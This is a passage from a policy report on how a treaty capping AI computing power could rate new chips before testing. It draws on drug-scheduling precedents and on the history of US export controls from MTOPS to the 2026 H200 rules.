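### Counting unrated chips as zero

If a treaty doesn't mention unrated chips, they will probably count as zero. Control lists usually work this way, leaving an item uncontrolled until somebody lists it. A government already at its limit of 1 million H100-equivalents could then install 200,000 Rubins, equal to about 1.8 million more, and report no change. When the rating arrived, the government would have to switch off most of its computing power to comply, and it would be more likely to ask for an exemption than to do that.

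The UN drug treaties show how producers respond to such a rule. A chemist who slightly alters a banned molecule has a new product that the treaties don't cover. In March 2015, a Colombian delegate told the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN body that votes on listings, that a new drug appeared almost every five days (CND Blog, *CND Day 1*, 2015). That is about 70 a year, and the Commission listed ten that day. At its 2026 session it listed three (WHO, 2026).

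The drafters of the 1961 drug convention tried to close this gap with provisional control, which UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020) describes. After a government or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN of a new substance, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs may order every party to treat it like the drugs in Schedule I, which include heroin, while the WHO reviews it. The 1971 convention, which covers drugs such as amphetamines and LSD, only requires each government to consider imposing controls of its own.

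Governments have rarely used either power. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) reports that governments had seriously considered provisional control only once before 2014, for the painkiller pentazocine in 1981. They decided against it and listed the drug in the ordinary way three years later.

Britain tried again in January 2014 with mephedrone, a stimulant that shops had sold as a "legal high". The WHO's experts reviewed it that June, and the Commission voted 47 to 0 to list it in March 2015. Listings under the 1971 convention take effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments of the decision, so this one could not bind any government before September 2015, 20 months after Britain's request. Until then, each government decided for itself whether to control the drug. India, for example, began controlling it only in February 2015,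 a month before the vote.

A chip treaty should therefore apply its interim rule automatically, without a vote on each chip. If it did need votes, governments could at least cast them by mail, as members of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs have done. Britain reported two new opioids, etorphine and acetorphine, in June 1966 (UNODC, 1968). The Commission adopted most of the WHO's recommendations by mail vote and left only one question for its next session, in December 1967 (UNODC, 1966).

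### Keeping unrated chips switched off

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has had the opposite default since 2011. Section S0 of its Prohibited List bans any drug that the rest of the list doesn't cover and that no government health authority has approved for human use. The ban applies even to drugs WADA has never heard of, so inventing a new drug doesn't get around it.

S0 doesn't cover drugs that are new to WADA but already approved somewhere. It therefore didn't cover meldonium, a heart drug that doctors in Russia and Latvia prescribed. WADA monitored its use during 2015 and banned it by name from January 1, 2016. By mid-April laboratories had reported more than 170 positive tests. The equivalent gap for chips would be a processor sold for graphics or scientific work, which its owner could claim was not an AI chip.

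The ban does little harm to honest athletes, because they rarely need an unapproved drug. But an honest data center owner buys a new chip because it is better than the old ones. If written off over five years, the $20 billion of Rubin systems sold in the quarter to October 2026 lose about $330 million in value each month they stand idle. The United States or China could impose that loss on the other just by disputing a test result.

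A rule of this kind can also turn into a permanent ban if nobody can pass the test. Hallam and colleagues describe a 2013 New Zealand law that let companies sell new recreational drugs once they had proved them low-risk. Dozens of products stayed on sale under interim approvals. In 2014 Parliament cancelled those approvals and barred companies from relying on animal tests. A decade later the regulator had not approved any products.

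Scher and colleagues include similar powers in the MIRI draft. Chip production would stop at any factory where the treaty's technical body could not track the output, and owners would have to power off hardware if inspectors could not verify its use. Neither provision mentions ratings, but a government could argue that inspectors can't verify the use of a chip whose speed they don't know. As a milder measure, the technical body could limit a chip's speed or the number formats it may use, so an owner could run a new chip at a capped speed while waiting for its rating.

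### Setting a high default

A high default rating lets owners run a new chip but gives them a reason to get it rated quickly. Drafters could set the default at the highest rating of any existing chip, but the Ascend 960DT, which should rate about 1.0 H100-equivalents, would then count as 8.8, the same as a Rubin. The same default would be too low for Rubin Ultra, which should rate about twice as high as Rubin.

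Basing the default on the same maker's earlier chips would be fairer. The H100's TPP was 3.2 times that of its predecessor, the A100, and no later Nvidia generation has had a bigger increase. A default of four times the TPP of the maker's fastest earlier chip would therefore have been high enough for every chip in the next table, where the 960DT's rating is based on its announced speeds.

| New chip | TPP of maker's fastest earlier chip | Default TPP | TPP from specifications | Default divided by rating |
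|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 4,992 | 19,968 | 15,824 | 1.3 |
| Blackwell GB200 | 15,824 | 63,296 | 40,000 | 1.6 |
| Blackwell Ultra GB300 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 60,000 | 2.7 |
| Rubin | 60,000 | 240,000 | 140,000 | 1.7 |
| Ascend 950DT | 12,500 | 50,000 | 8,752 | 5.7 |
| Ascend 960DT | 12,500 | 50,000 | 16,000 | 3.1 |

A high default would penalize the side with more new models, but neither side clearly has more. By the earlier estimate, American makers would need 6 to 10 new ratings a year and Chinese makers 5 to 10. The default would still hurt China more, because the 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C before it. Suppose 19% of each country's computing power were unrated, as with a six-month lag. Counting it all at the default would make China's total about 40% too high with chips like the 960DT, and the American total about 13% too high with chips like Rubin. Beijing would be unlikely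 to accept this as the ordinary rule for new chips. It might accept it as a penalty for makers that declared nothing, since a Chinese company could avoid it by filling in a form.

Experience with the drug treaties also suggests caution about what should trigger a high default. Hallam and colleagues object that provisional control restricts a substance before scientists have reviewed it, and early proposals have been too strict. Britain first asked for mephedrone to go in Schedule I, but the WHO recommended the less strict Schedule II. In March 2014 China proposed Schedule I for ketamine, an anesthetic that many poor countries depend on for surgery. The WHO advised against any listing. A year later China asked for the far milder Schedule IV, then agreed to postpone the question.

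If China's proposal had automatically imposed Schedule I controls, hospitals could have had trouble getting ketamine for that whole year. A chip treaty should therefore apply the default only after an event that inspectors can confirm, such as a missed filing date, and not on one government's accusation.

### Temporary controls that expire

American drug law has a faster version of provisional control. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can put a substance in Schedule I before a full scientific review if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. It must publish a notice at least 30 days beforehand. The order lasts two years, and the agency can extend it by a year if it has begun to list the substance permanently.

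The DEA used this power on JWH-018, a synthetic cannabinoid, announcing its plan in November 2010 and imposing control in March 2011. The UN Commission listed it four years later, in March 2015. Britain's version can be even quicker. Its advisory council recommended temporary control of five stimulants on March 31, 2015, and the order was in force by April 10, according to UNODC (2015). Each government could act alone, which neither party to a chip treaty could do.

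The American time limits have failed both by being extended for years and by leaving a drug uncontrolled. In February 2018 the DEA put all substances chemically related to fentanyl under temporary control for two years. Congress repeatedly extended the order, then made the control permanent in July 2025. The DEA's 1985 temporary order on MDMA (ecstasy) had already expired when a federal appeals court overturned the drug's permanent listing in 1987. MDMA was off the federal schedules for about three months, until the DEA listed it again in March 1988.

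An expired provisional rating would raise the same problem. The chip's owner would have a reason to let the deadline pass if the chip then counted as zero, and the rival government would have one if it counted at a high default. The treaty could remove both incentives by making the result depend on who missed the deadline. The chip would get the high default if its owner failed to supply a sample, and its provisional rating would become final if the testers or the rival government caused the delay.

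### Declared figures and the formula

Accepting the maker's declared figure puts almost no burden on an honest company, but it lets a dishonest one choose its own rating. A company may not even have to lie to do this. Nvidia, for example, could halve Rubin's rating by quoting the chip's true FP16 speed instead of its TPP.

A formula removes that choice, as long as the treaty fixes which formats count. Its errors are also fairly small, under 20% for recent chips if the raters read the announcements correctly, so neither government would gain much by delaying the final rating. But raters can't use the formula when a maker has announced no specifications, as with Google's first TPU.

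The most workable rule is therefore for the treaty body to apply the formula to speeds that makers must declare, and to use the high default only for makers that miss a deadline.

### A provisional procedure for the Ascend 960DT

The next table shows such a procedure, with illustrative deadlines. The dates assume that Huawei taped out the 960DT on March 31, 2026 and that customers first use it on March 31, 2027, in line with the earlier estimates.

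| Step | Deadline | Date for the 960DT | Result of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice | 14 days after tape-out | April 14, 2026 | high default from first use |
| Declared specifications | at announcement, or 180 days before first use if that is earlier | September 17, 2026 | high default from first use |
| Provisional number | 14 days after the declaration | October 1, 2026 | the maker's own calculation stands |
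| Samples for testing | 60 days before first use | January 30, 2027 | high default until the final number |
| Test results | 45 days after the samples arrive | March 16, 2027 | the provisional number becomes final |
| Final number | 14 days after the results | March 30, 2027 | the tested number takes effect |
| Corrected totals | 90 days after the final number | June 28, 2027 | the party is in breach |

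The notice would contain only a code name, the factory and the expected date of first use. Even this would have told the treaty body about the 960DT's earlier launch five months before Wang announced it.

The Chinese government would then declare each planned version's memory and its dense speed in FP16, FP8 and FP4. The speeds Xu announced give a provisional rating of 1.01 H100-equivalents. Xu left out the FP16 speed, which could raise the rating to about 1.11.

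Huawei announced the chip in September, so these specifications would have been public anyway. If Huawei had planned first use for January 4, 2027, the declaration would have been due on July 8, ten weeks before the announcement, and Beijing would have had to file it confidentially.

Inspectors should pick the samples themselves from finished production, so that Huawei cannot supply slowed chips. Testers would time a large matrix multiplication in each format, which takes only hours and needs no commercial software. Most of the 45 days would go on transport, setup and disputes about the results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical inspections can start at once, whereas tracking mechanisms built into chips would probably need better security first.

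A speed test doesn't prove that the chip has no hidden capacity. Huawei could disable some cores in the tested version and enable them later, or write firmware that recognizes the test and slows the chip down, as Volkswagen's diesel cars lowered their emissions during official tests. Ideally, inspectors would scan the silicon and compare it with the declared design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that comparison among the unsolved research problems. Until it is solved, inspectors could test chips again after a few months, choosing them at random from working data centers.

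On this timetable the 960DT would get its final rating one day before its launch. If Huawei supplied the samples only on launch day, the final rating would come 59 days later, on May 29. Until then each chip would count as 3.2 H100-equivalents instead of about 1. The higher count would affect Huawei's customers little in April and May, when few chips would be running. It would affect them a great deal by the autumn if the chip were still unrated, because Huawei plans to sell it then in supernodes of 4,096.

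National law should be ready for provisional numbers before the treaty body issues the first one. Australia prepared for provisional control under the 1961 drug convention with a 1967 act, section 8 of which let ministers extend the law to a new substance by regulation once the UN Commission ordered such control (Australian Government, 1967). Chip owners would need a faster process, such as a statute that gave the treaty body's numbers immediate effect.

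### Correcting past totals

When the final number differs from the provisional one, the treaty body has to recalculate every total that used it:

corrected total = reported total + number of chips in service × (final rating − provisional rating)

The 90-day register updates in the MIRI draft would tell the body how many chips of each type were in service at each update.

Suppose the final rating were delayed until the end of September 2027, and ten 960DT supernodes (40,960 chips) had by then been running for 60 days, counted at a provisional rating of 1.01. If the final rating were 1.11, China's counted total would have been about 3,900 H100-equivalents too low for those 60 days. If that total had been exactly at China's limit, China could make up for the excess by staying 3,900 below the limit for the next 60 days, or 1,950 below it for 120.

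Repayment can't undo what the chips did in the meantime. At full speed in FP16, 3,900 H100-equivalents perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 60 days, roughly 20 times the largest training run that the MIRI draft would allow. The draft would also have inspectors monitor what the chips were doing, so a ratings error alone would not let anyone train such a model. A treaty that only capped total computing power would lack this protection, so its drafters would have more reason to finish rating chips before they are first used.

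Dishonest declarations need a heavier penalty than honest errors. If inspectors catch a false declaration with probability p, and the owner must then give back m times the excess, the owner gains on average from cheating only when p × m is less than 1. If inspectors test every new type, p should be high, and giving back twice the excess would probably be enough. If they catch only one false declaration in three, the owner would have to give back more than three times the excess. An honest maker could avoid the penalty with a margin of error of, say, 10%.

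Overstated ratings are harder to settle fairly. A provisional rating would have overstated the Atlas 350 by 18%, and its owners might ask for a credit to use later. But the credit would let them exceed the limit, which would be no safer after a year of using less computing power. It would be better to give no credit and correct the rating quickly. Owners would then have a reason to hand over samples on time.

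### Trade secrets and military plans

The most serious objection to this procedure is that it would give a rival government early knowledge of secret products. Tape-out comes about a year before first use. A competitor that learned a chip's speed at that point could adjust its own prices or designs, and a military planner could estimate how much computing power the other side would have.

For ordinary commercial chips, the objection is weaker than it sounds. Huawei has published launch dates as far ahead as 2029, and Nvidia gives headline speeds more than a year before shipment. The notice at tape-out would contain no speeds. It would also reveal little that the treaty body didn't already know, because under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors would monitor chip production from fabrication onward. The START treaty set a precedent by having Washington and Moscow notify each other about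 new types of missile.

Governments could also prove that a specification existed on a certain date without revealing it. At tape-out, the maker's government would give the treaty body a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the specification. Nobody can reconstruct a detailed specification from its hash, but changing a single figure produces a different hash. When the government later filed the specification, the body could check that it matched the hash. Makers sometimes change designs after tape-out, as Nvidia did with Blackwell, so they would need a way to file a new hash with an explanation.

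The sample test is a bigger risk to secrecy, because foreign testers would have the chip in their hands. They could work under cameras in a laboratory in the maker's own country and take away only the measured speeds. Baker and colleagues discuss several technologies for checking AI activity without revealing sensitive data, many of which don't exist yet. In November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers likewise concluded that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

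Neither government would declare the speeds of its chips for military or intelligence use. Under the high default, a government could declare only how many of these chips it had, and each would count at four times the TPP of the maker's fastest earlier chip. The government would keep the speeds secret by giving up room under its limit. The rule would still fail if a secret chip were more than four times as fast as that earlier chip, or if the government never declared it. No interim rule can solve the second problem, which is a matter for intelligence agencies and inspections.

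### Provisional numbers that never become final

The fentanyl order shows how easily a temporary measure can last. A provisional rating might likewise last because officials would be busy with newer chips. This would do little harm if the chip's maker had declared its speeds honestly, since the error would probably be below 20%. The danger is a false declaration that nobody ever tests, so a provisional rating should become final only if inspectors had the samples and failed to finish on time.

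A dishonest owner could exploit that rule. Beijing could hand over the 960DT samples on time and then delay the testers with visa problems or missing cables until the 45 days ran out. The clock should therefore stop while the owner's government is obstructing the test, and the high default should apply until the test resumes. Somebody would still have to decide which side was causing the delay. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors of nuclear programs can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that a treaty could also make the refusal itself a breach.

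The rival government could also stall by claiming that every sample was suspect. It would gain nothing under the procedure above, because the provisional number would become final after 45 days. The MIRI draft would undermine this by letting either government veto the technical body's decisions, including a final rating. Drafters could limit the damage by providing that a vetoed rating leaves the provisional number in force. That number would probably be within 20% of the right one, and the government casting the veto would gain only if the error was in its favor.

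## Two cases where chips outran the threshold

The United States has twice tried to control computing hardware by setting a performance threshold in its export regulations, first for computers in the 1990s and then for AI chips from October 2022. The hardware outran the threshold both times. American officials could usually change the threshold without asking another government, so these cases give a rough idea of how quickly one can be updated when only one government has to agree.

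### Computer limits in MTOPS

In August 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers with a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance. The formula gave each machine a single speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a license for any machine above the limit. From January 1996 the limit depended on the destination. About 50 "Tier 3" countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, had one limit for civilian buyers and a lower one for military buyers.

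Congress then made the numbers harder to change. Under a defense act passed in November 1997, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a Tier 3 buyer any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. Four government departments had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter had to apply for a license. The president could raise this notice level, but the new level took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress justifying it. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

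The table shows the limits for Tier 3 countries, though the first two applied to all buyers. It is based on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) and a dated list in *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

| Announced | License limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Notice level (MTOPS) | Notice level in force | Required wait |
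|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – | – | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | – | – | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000, added by Congress in 1997 | – | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | January 2000 | 180 days |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 | 180 days |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 26, 2001 | 180 days |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 20, 2001 | 60 days |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 | 60 days |

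The license limit for civilian buyers could go up almost at once, while the notice level had to wait for Congress. The notice level of 28,000 MTOPS, for example, took effect after a 180-day wait and was replaced 22 days later.

### Desktop computers over the limit

By the autumn of 1999, the limit for military buyers and the notice level were both still 2,000 MTOPS, and some ordinary desktop processors had passed them. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), listed the speeds of processors on sale that October. Motorola's 400 MHz G4 reached 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's 700 MHz Athlon 2,130, while Intel's fastest Pentium III was below the threshold at 1,710. A server with eight slower Intel processors reached 8,983, more than the civilian limit had allowed until that July.

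Apple built the G4 into a desktop computer, the Power Mac, and advertised it on television surrounded by tanks. Civilian buyers in the 50 restricted countries needed only the advance notice, and military buyers needed a license. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* describes this rule as a Pentagon ban on sales in those countries.

On July 26, 1999, five weeks before Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, the president sent Congress a report proposing to raise the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS. The new level could not take effect until late January 2000, so for about six months exporters followed a threshold that the government itself considered out of date.

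Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for Tier 3 countries. Only 141 of them had required a license, so nearly all the notices concerned machines that no department wanted to stop.

The new limits were also too close to the next generation of products. The civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS, announced in July 1999, was 49 MTOPS above the estimated speed of an eight-processor Intel server due a year later. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials chose the 28,000 limit because the industry expected to sell a 26,000 MTOPS machine early in 2001. They were looking about six months ahead, but the notice level took about that long to come into force, so it was due for replacement almost as soon as it took effect. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

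A treaty body that based its limits on the next chip on the roadmap would have the same problem. It would do better to write a growth rule into the limit from the start, or to choose a number that doesn't depend on which chips are on sale.

### What GAO found about the measure

Drawing on the views of government experts and the computer industry, GAO reported in December 2000 that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid way to decide which computers needed a license. GAO had two main objections.

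The first was that the formula depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. In 1997 a group of officials, company representatives and academics had found that computers' real performance differed from their MTOPS ratings by up to a factor of two. The group expected larger errors as designs changed.

The second, more serious objection was that anyone could link cheap uncontrolled computers into a cluster. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts when the license limit was 28,000. Raising the limit to 70,000 would not have helped for long, because buyers could add more machines.

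GAO also criticized the reasons given for each increase. The law required the president to assess all the military uses of computers at the new level. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had found 172 military applications running on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's August 2000 report covered only 22. The White House mainly argued that nobody could control machines so widely on sale. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the increase to 190,000 MTOPS again relied mostly on availability. The limits were originally based on what a foreign military should not have, but by then they mostly followed what was on the market.

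A 1995 Stanford study for the same two departments had already called MTOPS a poor measure. Officials kept using it for another ten years, partly because nobody had agreed on a better one. Since 1999 they had considered counting processors, or using formulas that included memory or the links between processors. These ideas either led to disputes over definitions or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Today's TPP formula also leaves out memory and links, and the same objections would apply to adding them.

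### Adjusted Peak Performance

According to GAO's follow-up note, a panel from government and industry developed a replacement measure in response to a recommendation in GAO's 2000 report. The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and members accepted it that December. The American regulation adopting it took effect on April 24, 2006, more than five years after the report.

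The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. It multiplies this rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long lists of numbers at once and were the main processors in specialized supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraFLOP/s (WT). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the Bureau stopped counting operations on shorter numbers. Cheap desktop processors had gained instructions for video and sound that worked on short numbers, and counting these overstated the machines' scientific computing speed by up to a factor of two.

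BIS also had to convert its old limits into the new unit. For several, officials found a processor whose old rating equaled the limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. The oldest limit, 6 MTOPS, corresponded to Intel's 386 processor and became 0.00001 WT. A treaty that changed its formula could convert its caps similarly, although the parties would argue about which chip to use as the reference.

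The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) contains some rules that would suit a treaty. A computer with several operating modes gets the rating of its fastest mode, and exporters can usually calculate that rating from published specifications, without a benchmark. But one rule would be dangerous in a treaty: if only the manufacturer can unlock extra speed, the computer is rated as shipped and rated again when somebody unlocks it. This is reasonable when the manufacturer and the buyer are in different countries. Under a treaty, Huawei and the Chinese data centers using its chips would be on the same side, and locked cores could go uncounted until China needed them.

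APP did not solve the cluster problem, because the guide adds up processors joined by a manufacturer's special network but not those joined by standard networks such as Ethernet. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 processors rated 6.39 WT, far above the new license threshold of 0.75. The same number of equivalent processors in 1,024 Ethernet-linked servers rated 0.00624 WT, the same as a single server. Officials had accepted that they could not control clusters of ordinary machines, and the rule reflected that. The MIRI draft's rule on linked chips avoids this gap, at least on paper.

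Wassenaar's members have raised the threshold repeatedly since then. The table lists five of these decisions and omits some smaller steps between them. The dates come from BIS's rules, including Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), and from the list changes published by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2021).

| Agreed at Wassenaar | New threshold (WT) | In force in the United States | Delay (months) |
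|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 | April 2006 | 4½ |
| December 2009 | 1.5 | June 2011 | 18 |
| December 2015 | 12.5 | September 2016 | 9 |
| December 2017 | 29 | October 2018 | 10½ |
| December 2021 | 70 | February 2023 | 14 |

The threshold has apparently stayed at 70 WT since. By that February Nvidia had been shipping the H100 for several months, and a server with eight H100s does about 272 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Even with the lower weight of 0.3, that is about 82 WT, so a standard AI server exceeded the new threshold before it took effect.

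### The first AI chip limits

APP was no use for controlling AI chips because it gives a rating of zero to any processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic, however fast it runs the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI uses. Officials had removed these shorter numbers from the rating in 2006 to stop it overrating desktops.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on October 7 of that year, therefore used a different measure. Its stated aim was to limit China's access to advanced computing for weapons design, surveillance and military planning. A chip needed a license if it met two conditions:

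- its speed multiplied by its bit length, the forerunner of TPP, was at least 4,800
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more

Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it by a small margin on both measures. The H100 was far above both limits.

A chip fell outside the rule if it failed either condition, and slowing the links was much easier. On November 7, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and that the chip was already in production. Nvidia had some warning, because the government had sent it a letter in late August requiring licenses for the A100 and H100. The H800, an H100 with its links cut to 400, followed in March 2023.

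Both chips kept their full speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, although Nvidia cut the H800's 64-bit speed from the H100's 34 teraFLOP/s to about 1. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can work around them to a fair extent. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Those chips have the same total TPP as 2,048 H100s, which is 128 times the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

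### October 2023: TPP and performance density

BIS closed this gap on October 17, 2023, a year and ten days after the first rule. It dropped the link-speed condition, so any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license. It also added a test based on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a license if its density was 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a company could have sold customers larger numbers of small, efficient chips that were each below the TPP limit.

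BIS created a middle band below these limits, in which exporters had to notify the government before selling to China. A chip fell into the band if it had a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

On November 9, 23 days later, press reports described Nvidia's next Chinese chip, the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, 32 below the middle band. Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, and disabled most of its computing capacity. Its density is therefore only 2.9, under the limit of 3.2, so the density test, which BIS had designed to catch small chips, did not apply. Nvidia began taking orders in early 2024.

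The rule also covered a gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia replaced it in China ten weeks later with the RTX 4090D, at about 4,700. This was the closest modern equivalent to the Power Mac case, except that the company changed its product instead of the government changing the threshold.

### The H20 and the licenses of 2025

The H20 was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but its memory was larger (96 gigabytes against 80) and faster (4 terabytes a second against 3.35). That made it good for running trained language models. Measured by TPP, it counted as 0.15 of an H100.

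On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia in a letter that the H20 needed a license, as did any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the company said the government had promised to grant licenses, and in August the government issued the first ones under a deal that gave it 15% of the revenue. The H20's specifications did not change during the four months in which it went from free sale to a near ban to licensed sale.

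By late May 2025, about six weeks after the letter, press reports described a cheaper chip that Nvidia was preparing for China. This became the RTX Pro 6000D, which uses ordinary graphics memory at a reported 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the reported new limit of 1,400. The chip had little effect on China's computing power because Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips at all.

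### The H200 and the rules of 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue. BIS changed its rules in January 2026 to consider licenses case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and memory that runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but its TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips are far above the TPP limit, and BIS still presumes it will refuse licenses for them.

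The January rule included a second measure, memory speed, which TPP had not captured in the H20. It also required an independent American laboratory to test chips before they went to China, and it capped a product's sales to China at half of its U.S. sales. The test is a small precedent for the laboratory checks that a treaty would need, though no foreign government had to accept the result.

The most recent changes concern who uses a chip and where. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, reported that the California subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had exported more than $3 billion of Blackwell computers to Southeast Asia, where they served Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that stops Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in foreign data centers, according to *Recursive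 Self-Denial* by the research firm Rhodium Group. It also added license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion. Rhodium Group sees withdrawing the H200 licenses as one possible next step. No change to a chip's rating would have closed the rental gap, because the chips were already above the limit. A treaty would have to specify whether a rented chip counts toward the country where it is located or the country whose company uses it.

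### Weeks to respond, months to revise

The table shows Nvidia's response time, from the date of each rule to the first public report of the new chip. The last column shows the time from that report to the government's next rule covering the chip.

| Government's rule | Redesigned chip | Nvidia's response | Time until the government revised the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | A800 | 4 weeks | 49 weeks |
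| October 7, 2022 | H800 | 24 weeks | 30 weeks |
| October 17, 2023 | H20 | 3 weeks | 74 weeks |
| April 9, 2025 | RTX Pro 6000D | 6 weeks | – |

The H800 took longer because the H100 was new. For the A800 and H20, the government took about 11 and 22 times as long as Nvidia did. These ratios overstate Nvidia's speed a little, since it had probably begun work on the A800 when it received the August letter, and the H20 took some months to go from press reports to orders. Even if we count Nvidia's response time up to the H20's first orders, roughly 15 weeks, the government took nearly five times as long.

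Nvidia could move this fast because it didn't design new silicon for these versions. Slowing the links or disabling cores on a finished chip takes weeks. A treaty body should therefore expect variants to arrive much faster than the roadmaps suggest, particularly just after it changes a rule.

Procedure caused little of the government's delay. The letters of August 2022 and April 2025 took effect at once, so BIS could have used one to stop the H20 in November 2023. Officials had to decide that the chip mattered, then choose a new measure, then settle disputes inside the government about lost sales. The 180-day wait of the 1990s was the only long delay in either case that came mainly from procedure.

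### Old numbers and wrong measures

Some of these failures happened because the threshold was out of date, and others because the formula measured the wrong thing. Officials could correct an outdated threshold within months, but a poor formula could last for years.

| Case | What failed | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Desktops above 2,000 MTOPS, 1999 | old number | 6 months from the president's report |
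| MTOPS overrated desktops | wrong measure | over 5 years from GAO's report, 10 from the Stanford study |
| Clusters of uncontrolled computers | wrong measure | never corrected |
| A800 and H800 | wrong measure (link speed) | 12 months from the first rule |
| H20 | wrong measure (no memory) | 17 months |

The AI chip limits of 2022 and 2023 failed because chipmakers could get under the threshold while keeping most of what customers wanted, not because chips had become faster. The government wanted to hold China below a fixed level, so the threshold could stay at 4,800 as Nvidia's best chips went from 15,824 to 140,000.

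A treaty that rated chips by formula would largely avoid outdated numbers, but it could still measure the wrong thing. TPP is a better measure than MTOPS for AI, but it leaves out memory, which the MIRI draft limits separately and only for clusters. That limit would work fairly well against the H20, since 14 H20s exceed the memory allowance for an unmonitored cluster, while it takes 107 to exceed the computing allowance. A national cap based on TPP alone would let a country hold almost seven H20s in place of one H100, with about eight times the total memory speed.

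### Sales rules and a count of owned chips

Export limits differ from a treaty in ways that make the comparison imperfect, and they don't all point in the same direction.

A chip rated just below an export threshold does not count at all, which is why Nvidia aimed for 2,368 and not 2,000. Under a cap on total computing power, every chip counts in proportion to its rating, so a maker gains very little by lowering a chip's rating by 32 points. Designing a chip to fall just below a threshold would still work wherever a treaty sets one, as the MIRI draft does at 16 H100-equivalents.

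A sales rule also doesn't cover chips that customers already have. When BIS closed the A800 and H800 gap in October 2023, the chips sold during the previous year stayed in Chinese data centers. A treaty could apply a corrected rating to every chip in service, so a late correction would be more useful than it was to BIS. But owners would then have to switch some chips off, so they would resist the correction much more strongly than Nvidia's customers had reason to.

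The politics of a treaty would also be different. BIS was writing rules for a rival's purchases, and its main opponents were American companies that wanted the revenue. The parties to a treaty would be rating their own chips as well as each other's, and either could refuse a change. Washington took 12 and 17 months to correct its measures with no foreign government involved, so those times are probably closer to the minimum for a treaty than to the average.

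The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to counting a country's total chip performance. For most countries outside a group of close allies, it would have limited imports of advanced chips to a combined TPP of 790 million over three years, equal to about 50,000 H100s. New chip types would have counted toward the limit in proportion to their TPP, without a new threshold for each one. The government abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, so we don't know how chipmakers would have responded to a limit on the total.

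## How late a rating can be before a limit stops binding

A late rating does no harm if the provisional one was right. A limit on computing power loses force when lateness lets one party hold noticeably more than it agreed to, or makes the other party believe that it does. Officials could test for this in three ways:

- late ratings miscount more computing power than the parties agreed to tolerate
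- chipmakers redesign their products around a rule faster than the parties revise it
- governments stop relying on the official total and plan with their own estimates

Only the miscount gives a deadline in months.

### A deadline for the final rating

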